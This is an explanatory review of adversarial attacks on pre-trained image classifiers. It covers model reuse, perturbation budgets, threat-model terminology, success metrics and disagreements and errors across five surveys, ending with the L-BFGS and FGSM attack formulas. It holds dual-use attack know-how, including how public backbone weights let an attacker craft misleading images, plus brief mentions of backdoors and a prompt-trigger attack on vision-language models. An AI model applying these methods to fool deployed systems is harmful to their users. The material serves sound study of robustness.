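# Adversarial attacks on pre-trained vision models and the surveys that review them

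## Pre-trained vision models, reuse and the terms of an attack

An adversarial attack on a vision model is an attempt to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker usually alters the image, often by so little that a person sees no difference, and sometimes tampers with the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the idea to work on simpler classifiers in 1988 and 2004. The modern form dates from 2013, when two research groups independently found how to compute such alterations for neural networks.

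Many people who use vision models download a pre-trained model, a network whose weights are already learned, and adapt it to their own task instead of training one from scratch. An attacker can download the same model. How much that helps the attacker depends on which parts the user kept.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier uses an image's pixels to compute a score for each class. A colour image of height h and width w enters the network as a list of 3hw numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the rest of the calculation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which typically multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score, called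 a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The classifier then chooses the class with the highest probability.

Training searches for weights that make the model classify labelled images correctly. It does this by reducing the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Calculus is used to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The same method can find how a small change in each pixel would affect it, and most attacks start with that calculation.

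Two image recognition datasets recur throughout the literature. ImageNet has large images in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has small images in 10 classes.

*Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) divides a vision network into three main parts: the backbone, the decoder and the head. The backbone is a long series of layers that extracts features from the image, and most of the training goes into adjusting its weights. The decoder, usually smaller, processes the features and connects the backbone to the head. The head is often the smallest part and does the final task, such as choosing a class. A plain classifier can have no decoder, and its head can be a single layer.

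### Why people reuse weights, and how

People reuse pre-trained models mainly to avoid the cost of training a large network from scratch, which for most users would mean paying again for data, computing time and expertise. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) links the spread of pre-trained models in software to the growing expense of training. Registries such as Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub now distribute models much as package managers distribute code, but many of the models come without clear documentation of their training data or version.

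Davis and colleagues distinguish three forms of reuse:

- **Conceptual reuse** takes the idea and leaves the weights. An engineer reads a paper and rebuilds the architecture or algorithm, perhaps because of a licence or because the team works in a different software framework.
- **Adaptation reuse** takes an existing model and changes it to solve a different task.
- **Deployment reuse** takes a model that already does the right task and converts it to run in another framework or on other hardware.

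One project can involve all three. A team might implement a decision component described in a paper, adapt a public feature extractor as the backbone, and then convert the model for a specialised chip.

The forms of reuse differ in how much an attacker learns about the target by downloading the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open model ecosystem, counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's weights; using the same architecture or code is not enough. By that test conceptual reuse produces no derived model, and an attacker who downloads the original learns only the design. Deployment reuse leaves the weights nearly or exactly as published. Adaptation falls in between and seems to be the most common form. In *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026) found 1,833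 natural-science papers that reused a pre-trained model, and counted adaptation in 1,329 of them, deployment in 318 and conceptual reuse in 50. These figures cover models of every kind, including vision, and a language model did the labelling. The count for conceptual reuse is probably too low, because the search terms included "Hugging Face" and "Pre-Trained Model", which are more likely to find papers that use downloaded weights than papers that rebuild a network from its description. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found large family trees of fine-tuned models among 1.86 million entries on Hugging Face.

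Users usually adapt a pre-trained classifier by replacing its head and training on their own images. For example, a model trained on ImageNet has a head with 1,000 outputs, none of them useful for sorting photographs of leaves into five diseases. The user discards that head, attaches a new one with five outputs and random weights, and trains on the leaf photographs. The user can choose which of the model's weights this training changes.

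Fine-tuning updates some or all of the backbone's weights along with the head's, normally in small steps to keep most of what the backbone has already learned. Head-only training leaves the backbone unchanged. If the backbone produces 2,048 features per image, a single-layer head for five classes has 2,048 × 5 weights and 5 offsets, so the user trains only 10,245 numbers. This takes little compute and works with few images, but it also means that the deployed backbone is an exact copy of the public one. An attacker who downloads the public backbone can calculate which features any altered image will produce inside the user's system, without having seen that system. After fine-tuning, the attacker's copy only approximates the deployed backbone, and how closely it does so has to be measured.

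### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formal statement that much later work uses. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

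The adversarial example is then x + δ, the image with the highest loss among those within distance ε, the perturbation budget, of the original. Unlike training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss, the attack keeps θ fixed and changes the input to raise it.

The perturbation with the highest loss does not always make a model answer wrongly. In a model with three classes, one permitted perturbation might leave the correct class at a probability of 0.40 and the other two at 0.30 each, so the model still answers correctly. A second might leave the correct class at 0.45 and raise another class to 0.55, which produces an error even though the loss is lower. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, therefore count an attack as successful when the highest-scoring class is no longer y and δ stays within the permitted set. In practice,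 attackers maximise some loss and then check the label.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the objective more loosely, as maximizing the difference between the model's output before and after the change. This version is useful when the attacker has only a backbone, which produces no class probabilities without a head. There is then no classification loss to raise, but the attacker can still push the features as far as possible from their original values.

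The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Three are in wide use, and Carlini and Wagner explain each:

- The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed, and ignores by how much.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Every pixel may move, but none by more than the budget.

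Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ℓ∞ budgets are written as fractions with a denominator of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the image classifier VGG-19 correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, but misclassifies it after changes within this budget that a person cannot see.

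RobustBench fixes the budgets that most papers now follow: 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Budgets in different norms cannot be converted into each other, so an accuracy figure under attack means little without both the norm and ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

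None of these norms measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The norm-bounded formula also leaves out whole families of attack. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes visible patches placed on part of a scene, and images generated from scratch that the model classifies differently than a person would.

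### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights, so they either query the model and study its outputs or compute adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different model whose weights they have. The surrogate method relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on others.

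Authors draw the line between white-box and black-box attacks in different places. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, call an attack black-box even when the attacker knows the architecture or the training procedure, as long as the weights are hidden. Vassilev and colleagues put partial knowledge in a separate grey-box class. Akhtar and colleagues, in the later survey, use "restricted knowledge white-box" instead of grey-box. An attack on a fine-tuned classifier that uses its public backbone could carry any of these three labels. The attacker has no access to the victim's own weights, but has the weights from which they were fine-tuned. If the user trained only a head, most of the victim's weights are identical to the ones the attacker has. It is therefore safer to ask which weights the attacker had than to rely on the label.

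Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference is large on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by confusing one dog breed with another, while a targeted one may have to make the model choose an unrelated class from the 999 wrong ones.

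All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input at the time of use without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker corrupts the model by controlling some of the training data, the labels, the code or the model's parameters. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training, then sets it off at the time of use by adding a trigger pattern to the image. Akhtar and colleagues use "poisoning", "trojan" and "backdoor" more or less as synonyms, whereas the NIST taxonomy treats backdoors as one of several kinds of poisoning. Davis and colleagues separately list attacks that alter a network after training, for example by hiding malware in its weights.

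Akhtar and colleagues define evasion attacks as attacks that fool "pre-trained models" at test time. They are contrasting test time with training time, so "pre-trained" here means any model whose training is over, whether or not someone else downloads and adapts it. A survey can therefore cover many attacks on pre-trained models in this sense but include very little about reuse.

### Counting the damage

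Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues define this strictly, counting an image only if the model is right for every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check that exactly for a network of useful size. With norm-bounded perturbations, the problem is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and probably none exists) even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look safer than it is.

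RobustBench tries to limit the problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. The top CIFAR-10 entry in an early edition had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack; adding one further attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%. This tiny difference gives some reassurance about AutoAttack's reliability on models of this type. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, still took its figures from the leaderboard, including 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. All of these models were trained against attacks, so their scores don't show how an ordinary downloaded model would perform.

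Papers calculate attack success rate over different sets of images, so it isn't always the reverse of robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 760 of those 800. The other 200 were misclassified before the attack and remain so.

- Clean accuracy is 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- Robust accuracy is 40 / 1,000 = 4%.
- The success rate over the images that the model first got right is 760 / 800 = 95%.
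- The error rate over all images is 960 / 1,000 = 96%.

Here the last two figures differ by a single point, so confusing them would do no harm. With a weaker model the difference is serious. If clean accuracy is 60%, the model gets 400 images in 1,000 wrong before any attack, and an author who counts errors over all images can report 40% "success" for an attack that does nothing. Carlini and Wagner similarly note that for a classifier that is 80% accurate, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. This matters more for models fine-tuned on small or difficult datasets, which often have modest clean accuracy, than for the standard benchmarks.

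Surveys differ in how they measure an attack's success. Guo and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples, which leaves open whether the attacker began with images that the model already got wrong. Akhtar and Mian (2018) defined the fooling rate as the share of images on which the model changes its prediction, while Akhtar and colleagues (2021) defined it as the share of adversarial images on which the prediction is incorrect. Applied to all 1,000 images in the example, the 2021 definition gives 96%. The 2018 definition gives between 76% and 96%, because it counts the 760 flipped images plus any of the 200 images that the model already got wrong and that move to a different wrong label. An attack that does nothing scores 0% on the 2018 definition and 20% on the 2021 definition.

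*ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks with heavily simplified weights, divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, which makes it easier to compare models that differ in clean accuracy. In the example, the ratio is 4 / 80 = 5%, the complement of the 95% success rate. The ratio alone doesn't show how accurate a model was before the attack, so a paper that reports it should also give the clean accuracy.

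## What the surveys cover and how they classify attacks

Surveys are the usual way into this literature, which runs to thousands of papers, but they cover different papers and sometimes give the same attack different names. Akhtar and Mian published a survey in 2018 and a sequel with two co-authors in 2021, and Guo and colleagues published theirs in 2025. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers both image classifiers and large vision-language models, which take an image with a text prompt and answer in text. For *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which concentrates on attacks computed on one model and used against another, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran the attacks themselves.

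### Which papers each survey includes

Akhtar and Mian reviewed work up to the start of 2018 and presented their paper as the first comprehensive survey of attacks in computer vision. They wrote for readers who knew only the basics of deep learning. They chose papers by judgement and tried to include as many as they could, but did not claim to be exhaustive. They described popular attacks, and attacks typical of a growing line of research, at greater length, often with formulas, and gave the rest a sentence or two each.

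Akhtar and colleagues report that researchers had posted over 3,000 more preprints on attacks and defences by 2021. They mainly selected peer-reviewed papers from leading computer vision and machine learning venues, "to ensure authenticity". This is the clearest selection rule in the five surveys, but peer review takes months, so the rule leaves out the newest attacks. Peer review also does not guarantee sound experiments. Wang and colleagues found that some methods fail to beat established baselines when every attack runs under the same conditions, and they suspect that the original comparisons were unfair.

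Zhang and colleagues start from 2014, the year they give for the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks (Akhtar and colleagues give 2013). They state no search terms or inclusion criteria. They cite both earlier Akhtar surveys as examples of classical reviews that often miss the latest advances.

Guo and colleagues cover attacks ranging from the first gradient methods to those that use diffusion models, along with constructive uses such as testing biometric authentication and protecting images from generative models. Their statement of scope lists the kinds of attack they wanted to include but does not explain how they searched for papers. They also repeat success rates from the original studies without making them comparable: 87% for patterns of projected light, over 90% for a transparent display and 99% for reflected light. Those studies attacked different models, so the figures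 are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The survey also describes the same two critiques of gradient-sign attacks twice, in successive paragraphs, and a quick reader could mistake them for four independent papers.

Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and collected more than 100 attacks in what they describe as the most extensive overview of transfer attacks to date. They set the attacks' ℓ∞ budget at 16/255, four times the budget that the RobustBench leaderboard uses on ImageNet, so their success rates are not comparable with RobustBench's robust accuracies. Their comparison excludes combinations of attacks from different families.

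| Survey | Work covered | How the authors chose papers | How they sort attacks | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian | Up to the start of 2018 | Popular or representative attacks, by judgement | Laboratory or real-world testing | The threat is real and general; its causes need more study |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Mainly since 2018 | Mostly peer-reviewed papers from leading venues | Generation, then task and physical setting | The field has matured; newer attacks refine older ones and reach more tasks |
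| Zhang and colleagues | From 2014 | No stated rule | Method of generation, and the property that the designers wanted to improve | Vision-language attacks extend the traditional ones; targeted attacks still transfer poorly |
| Guo and colleagues | First gradient attacks to diffusion models | Named kinds of attack, no search procedure | What the attacker changes: pixels, physical objects or latent features | Attacks are both threats and tools; protection against style transfer needs work |
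| Wang and colleagues | Transfer attacks, mainly on image classifiers | Over 100 attacks from hundreds of papers | Six families of method | Some methods do not beat established baselines in an equal test |

### What the categories separate

Akhtar and Mian divide attacks mainly by where the original researchers tested them. In the laboratory group, the attacker feeds altered images straight into a network and measures the effect on a standard dataset. In the real-world group, the attack has to work under practical conditions. Akhtar and Mian don't apply this division consistently. Attacks on networks that recognize face attributes, such as lipstick, are in the real-world group even though the researchers used digital images from a standard benchmark. BadNets, a backdoor that an attacker plants during training, is listed under road signs because its designers demonstrated it on a stop sign.

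The 2021 survey by Akhtar and colleagues distinguishes physical attacks from real-world attacks. In a physical attack, the attacker has no access to the digital image and must change the object or its lighting. A real-world attack targets a working system rather than a model in a laboratory. Uploading an altered file to a commercial image classifier is therefore a real-world attack but not a physical one. The survey also divides the research into two generations. Before 2018, researchers developed the core algorithms, mostly for classification. Later researchers refined those algorithms and turned more often to other tasks.

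Guo and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker changes, and their latent-space category is the most relevant to people who reuse backbones. A latent representation is the list of features that a network computes inside itself. The category mixes two procedures:

- The attacker encodes an image with a generative model, alters the encoding and decodes it into a new image. The result can differ from the original in shape, colour or texture.
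- The attacker changes the image so that the features inside the victim network move away from those of the correct class. Their examples include the Feature Distribution Attack, which pushes the features in several layers towards those of another class.

The second procedure suits an attacker who has only a backbone. The 2018 survey describes an early version in two sentences, in a list of miscellaneous attacks. In that version, Sabour and colleagues made the internal representation of one image resemble that of an image from another class.

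Zhang and colleagues classify each attack by how it produces an adversarial example and by what its designers wanted to improve. An attack can produce the example in a single step, in many steps, by solving an optimisation problem, by searching, or with a generative model. Its designers may have wanted to improve transferability, robustness to physical conditions, stealth, speed, or control over the heatmaps that people use to interpret a model's answer. An attacker with the last aim might leave a diagnosis of pneumonia correct but make the heatmap highlight the wrong lung.

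Sorting by aim tells a reader why a method exists, but the boundaries are loose. The patch-wise attack PI-FGSM moves part of a pixel's excess change to its neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues discuss it both as a better iteration rule and as a way to smooth the perturbation. Wang and colleagues give each attack one place, according to what it changes in the calculation:

- Gradient-based attacks change how the gradient is computed or accumulated from step to step.
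- Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image.
- Attacks with a new objective replace the usual classification loss, mostly with one based on features.
- Generation-based attacks train a network to produce the perturbation.
- Model-related attacks alter the forward or backward calculation inside the surrogate.
- Ensemble attacks use several surrogates together.

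The two surveys sort attacks into different categories. For example, Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) looks for an adversarial example whose neighbours also fool the model. Wang and colleagues class it as gradient-based, while Zhang and colleagues put it under methods that seek flat regions of the loss. Both classifications are correct, but a reader counting attacks of one kind will get different totals from the two surveys.

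### Black-box, grey-box and other conflicting terms

The surveys disagree most about how to classify attacks that query a model without access to its internals. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), for example, estimates the victim model's gradient from its outputs on slightly different images. Akhtar and Mian call ZOO a black-box attack, while Zhang and colleagues call it grey-box. They disagree in the same way about the one-pixel attack, which needs only the class probabilities that the victim model returns. Zhang and colleagues know that their usage is unconventional, but they argue that an attacker who receives outputs from the victim model has extracted information from it, so "black-box" should mean an attack computed entirely on a surrogate model.

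That distinction is reasonable, since a model's owner can limit or monitor queries but may see nothing of an attack prepared elsewhere. However, "grey-box" already had a meaning. Guo and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows part of the model, such as its architecture, or has similar training data. Zhang and colleagues use it for that attacker and also for one who knows only the victim model's answers. Grey-box success rates from the two surveys are therefore not comparable.

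| What the attacker has | Akhtar and Mian | Akhtar and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's answers to queries | Black-box | Black-box, query-based | Grey-box | Black-box | Black-box, score- or decision-based |
| A surrogate only | Black-box | Black-box, sometimes "zero-knowledge" | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box, transfer-based |
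| The victim's architecture but not its weights | Black-box | Restricted-knowledge white-box | Grey-box | Grey-box | Black-box |

Dividing attacks into score-based and decision-based is more useful than dividing them into white-box and black-box. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the number the victim model returns for each class and can tell whether a small change helped. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which most small changes don't alter. Akhtar et al. and Wang et al. both make this distinction.

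"Surrogate" also has two meanings. Akhtar and colleagues use it as a synonym for "substitute model", a model that the attacker trains to copy the victim's predictions. Wang and colleagues use it for any model that the attacker can see inside and uses to compute adversarial examples. A backbone downloaded from a public registry fits only the second, broader definition. Training a copy usually means querying the victim for labels, whereas downloading a backbone requires no contact with the victim.

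Zhang and colleagues define transferability as an adversarial example's ability to work on several models. They treat it as one kind of generalisation, alongside perturbations that work on many images or in many physical environments. Guo and colleagues also apply the term to transfer between tasks, such as from classification to object detection, and between models trained on different datasets. If an attacker computes a perturbation on a backbone trained on ImageNet and uses it against a leaf-disease classifier fine-tuned from that backbone, this is transfer across models, tasks and datasets under the broader definition. The two models may share most of their weights, but neither definition takes this into account.

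Both surveys define poisoning, but neither makes it a main subject. Akhtar and colleagues set it aside because they mostly study attacks on clean pre-trained models. Zhang and colleagues borrow three headings from computer security: availability, which an attacker harms by exhausting a system's resources; confidentiality, which an attacker breaks by extracting weights or training data; and integrity, which an attacker breaks by making the outputs wrong. They place both poisoning and evasion under integrity, but review only evasion, which they call "adversarial attacks" for simplicity.

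The surveys define poisoning differently. Akhtar and colleagues define it as an attack that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Zhang and colleagues also count corruption that needs no trigger, and they separate poisoned data from poisoned models, whose structure or parameters the attacker has altered. Their text treats backdoors as a subset of poisoning, but the caption of their overview diagram treats them as a subset of *data* poisoning. The caption would exclude a backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into published weights, which is an obvious way to attack people who download them. The NIST taxonomy avoids this problem by counting altered parameters as poisoning too.

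The names of attacks can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues describe AnyDoor as a backdoor attack, although it doesn't change the model. The attacker alters the image so that the model misbehaves when a chosen word, such as "SUDO", appears in the prompt. This is evasion by their own definition, which requires a backdoor attack to hide a trigger in the model. LatentPoison, in the survey by Guo and colleagues, perturbs the encoding of an image inside a generative model rather than poisoning training data.

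### Errors in the summary tables

Akhtar and Mian summarized the main attacks in a twelve-row table, with columns for the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack is targeted, the perturbation norm, the number of steps and the strength. Several entries contradict the survey's text.

| Attack | Entry in the table | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ∞ norm | The attacker minimises an ℓ2 norm |
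| L-BFGS | One-shot | The attacker runs a numerical optimiser and searches for a suitable constant |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Targeted | The formula uses the image's true label, and the targeted version is a separate variant |
| Iterative least-likely class method (ILCM) | Not targeted | The attacker aims at the class that the model considers least likely |
| Houdini | Targeted | Its designers demonstrated both targeted and untargeted attacks |
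| Adversarial transformation networks | ℓ∞ norm | Part of the loss keeps the image perceptually similar, and the text names no norm |

L-BFGS, which takes its name from the optimiser that it uses, was the first of these attacks. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation ρ that gives an image I a chosen wrong label ℓ:

minimise ‖ρ‖₂ subject to C(I + ρ) = ℓ and I + ρ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where C is the classifier and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. It might explain the ℓ∞ entry, because it limits each value separately. But it limits the final value and not the size of the change: a black pixel could turn white without breaking it. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would forbid that.

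The same passage has a mathematical slip. Because the problem is hard to solve directly, the attacker minimises c|ρ| plus the loss for the wrong label. Akhtar and Mian write that the attacker looks for the minimum c that produces the wrong label. But c penalises the size of the perturbation, so a smaller c permits a larger change. To get the smallest successful perturbation, the attacker needs the largest c at which the attack still works.

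The entry for FGSM is wrong for a simpler reason. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true label and adds ε times its sign to the image. This makes the correct answer less likely but doesn't control which wrong answer replaces it. To target a particular class, the attacker must use that class's label and subtract the step, as Akhtar and Mian explain in their text. For ILCM, the iterative version, they mention only the change of label. A reader who changed the label but still added the step would move the image away from the target class.

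ILCM also shares a row with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is untargeted, so the row cannot classify both correctly. A corrected table would put L-BFGS under ℓ2 and iterative, FGSM under untargeted, and BIM and ILCM on separate rows.

The column for the number of steps also has a problem that correcting entries won't solve. An adversarial transformation network takes a long time to train but then produces each adversarial example in a single pass. The table lists it as iterative, which describes the training, but an attacker who wants to know how fast the attack runs on a new image would expect "one-shot". Zhang and colleagues handle this better by giving generative models their own category.

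The strength ratings have the weakest basis, because Akhtar and Mian award asterisks according to their impression of the literature. They give FGSM three and the one-pixel attack two. The survey's text lists an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet for FGSM and a success rate of 70.97% on the tested images for the one-pixel attack. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because they come from different tests and an error rate is not a success rate. Akhtar and Mian don't explain how they weighed such differences, or whether "strong" means a high success rate, a small perturbation or few assumptions about the attacker.

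The later surveys also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues write that higher values of three image-quality measures, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, all indicate a stealthier attack on a vision-language model. That is true only of SSIM, which measures similarity. LPIPS and FID measure distance, so lower values indicate a stealthier attack, as Guo and colleagues state.

Wang and colleagues define a benign sample as one that the network classifies correctly, but their formula for attack success counts every adversarial example that the victim model misclassifies, which can include images that the model misclassified before the attack.

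### Where the conclusions differ

Akhtar and Mian wrote partly to answer researchers who regarded adversarial examples as a curiosity, and they concluded that the threat to deep learning in practice is real. Printed images had fooled a phone app, and a 3D-printed turtle had fooled a classifier from many angles. But they also report a finding by Lu and colleagues that stop signs that had fooled a road-sign classifier did not fool two standard object detectors. The evidence in 2018 therefore supported their conclusion better for classifiers than for detectors.

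The surveys differ more on why adversarial examples exist. The best-known explanation is that neural networks behave almost linearly. A linear model computes a score w·x + b, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If an attacker gives every small change the same sign as its weight, all the changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each weight has a size of 0.01, shifting every value by 8/255 in the right direction raises the score by about 0.96. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.02.

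Akhtar and Mian accept that linearity promotes vulnerability, because several independent papers identify it as a cause, but they doubt that it is the only one. They cite Tanay and Griffin, who found classes of images on which a linear classifier does not suffer from adversarial examples. If they are right, linearity alone does not make a model vulnerable.

Zhang and colleagues leave the question open and list other explanations. Training data can't cover every possible image, so a model may have blind spots or draw its boundaries too close to the data. The model's output may change steeply near those boundaries. It may also rely on fine, high-frequency detail that people hardly notice, although other researchers have found networks vulnerable to low-frequency changes too. Zhang and colleagues add that the wide use of FGSM, which came out of the linear explanation, shows that the linear assumption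 holds in practice. That argument is weak because FGSM needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction over a short distance, and many non-linear functions have one.

Akhtar and Mian concluded that adversarial examples often transfer to other networks, especially ones with a similar architecture. Zhang and colleagues put the transfer rate of untargeted attacks at around 90%, even against defences, and report that targeted attacks transfer far less often. They cite a single study for the 90% and don't state the surrogate model, victim model or budget, so the figure is better treated as one method's result in one set of tests than as a typical rate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is better for comparing methods because it fixes the surrogate, the images and the budget.

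### What the surveys offer people who reuse models

None of these surveys defines accuracy after fine-tuning as a measure of success. Akhtar and Mian use the fooling rate. Zhang and colleagues list success rates, transfer rates and the share of adversarial examples that stop working after printing or photography. Guo and colleagues include a closer measure, transfer across tasks and datasets, but it doesn't require the two models to share any weights. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the surrogate and victim models all classify 1,000 ImageNet-style images, so the results apply more directly to another ImageNet classifier than to a model adapted to different classes.

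Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey includes one finding about fine-tuning. It reports that the backdoor misbehaviour planted in BadNets persisted "to a reasonable extent" after further training on additional data, but gives no figure.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of shared backbones, though they don't make the point themselves. In their table of vision-language models under attack, 17 of the 21 models classed as open use an image encoder from the CLIP family, which learns to match images with text. When they discuss future attacks, they suggest that the models' shared Transformer architecture may help adversarial examples transfer. Their table shows that many of these models have more in common than an architecture, since they use the same type of pre-trained encoder, often in the same size. How much that helps an attacker depends on whether the developers kept the encoder's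 weights.

One proposed reason that attacks transfer between models is that different models learn similar weights. In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained ImageNet networks have dissimilar weights, and they suggest that the explanation may hold only for simpler datasets such as CIFAR-10. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with the public model's weights, so results from independently trained models could underestimate the risk to someone who fine-tunes a public one.

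Attacks of this kind are hard to find in the surveys. Zhang and colleagues mention AdvEncoder and AdvCLIP, two attacks on pre-trained encoders, but discuss them among methods that train a generator to produce universal perturbations. An attack that uses only a vision-language model's known image encoder appears separately, under grey-box attacks. Wang and colleagues include a short overview of transfer between tasks, but they sort attacks into six families by how the attacker computes a perturbation, not by how the surrogate and the victim are related.

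Software engineering researchers treat model reuse as a supply-chain problem. To guard against threats such as the hidden malware that Davis and colleagues list, users can inspect the download or check where it came from. Those checks do not protect against an attacker who leaves the published model unchanged and alters only the images.

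## Attacks by someone who has the model's weights

If a company deploys a published model without changing it, an attacker can download the same weights and calculate how each pixel affects the loss. The results also hold for the company's copy. In this kind of attack, called a white-box attack, the attacker can try thousands of perturbations on their own computer and submit only an image that already works, so a limit on queries gives the company little protection.

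The attacker's copy of the model doesn't always match the deployed system exactly. The system may resize or crop an image before the network processes it, and a model converted for other hardware may round numbers differently. A change of one or two steps in each pixel's value may not survive resizing, so the attacker needs to know or guess how the system prepares its images.

Carlini and Wagner assume the attacker has full access to the model, and call this realistic because an attacker without the weights can often train a substitute. An attacker doesn't need a substitute if the model is public. Many of the classic experiments used downloaded networks such as GoogLeNet and Inception v3, so they directly match the case where someone deploys a public pre-trained model.

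Researchers developed two kinds of white-box attack. One searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and the other searches for the most damaging change within a set size limit.

### L-BFGS: the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that gives an image a chosen wrong label t. A condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they added the loss for that label to the quantity they were minimising:

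minimise c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first term keeps the change small and the second moves the image towards the target class. L-BFGS is a standard numerical optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. It solves the problem for one value of c, so the attacker repeats the calculation with other values to find the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues describe this as a search for the minimum c, but it should be a search for the largest c that works. Akhtar and Mian repeat this error in their survey.

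The attack succeeded on every network the researchers tried. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. They also trained a car classifier on the features of a large network that had already learned from YouTube images, without fine-tuning that network, and small changes to the images made the classifier miss cars.

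Their comparison with random noise shows that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. They used MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise more than four times as large left it at 95.7%.

The method is slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed it at over 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a laptop.

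### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial examples that were cheap enough to use during training, and they gave up on finding the smallest one. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss near an image as a straight slope:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient, with one entry for each pixel value. A positive entry means that raising the value raises the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it does. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker gains most by moving every value the full distance in its harmful direction:

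x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

If the linear approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient g. The attacker needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FGSM took 0.18 seconds and L-BFGS took over 50 seconds.

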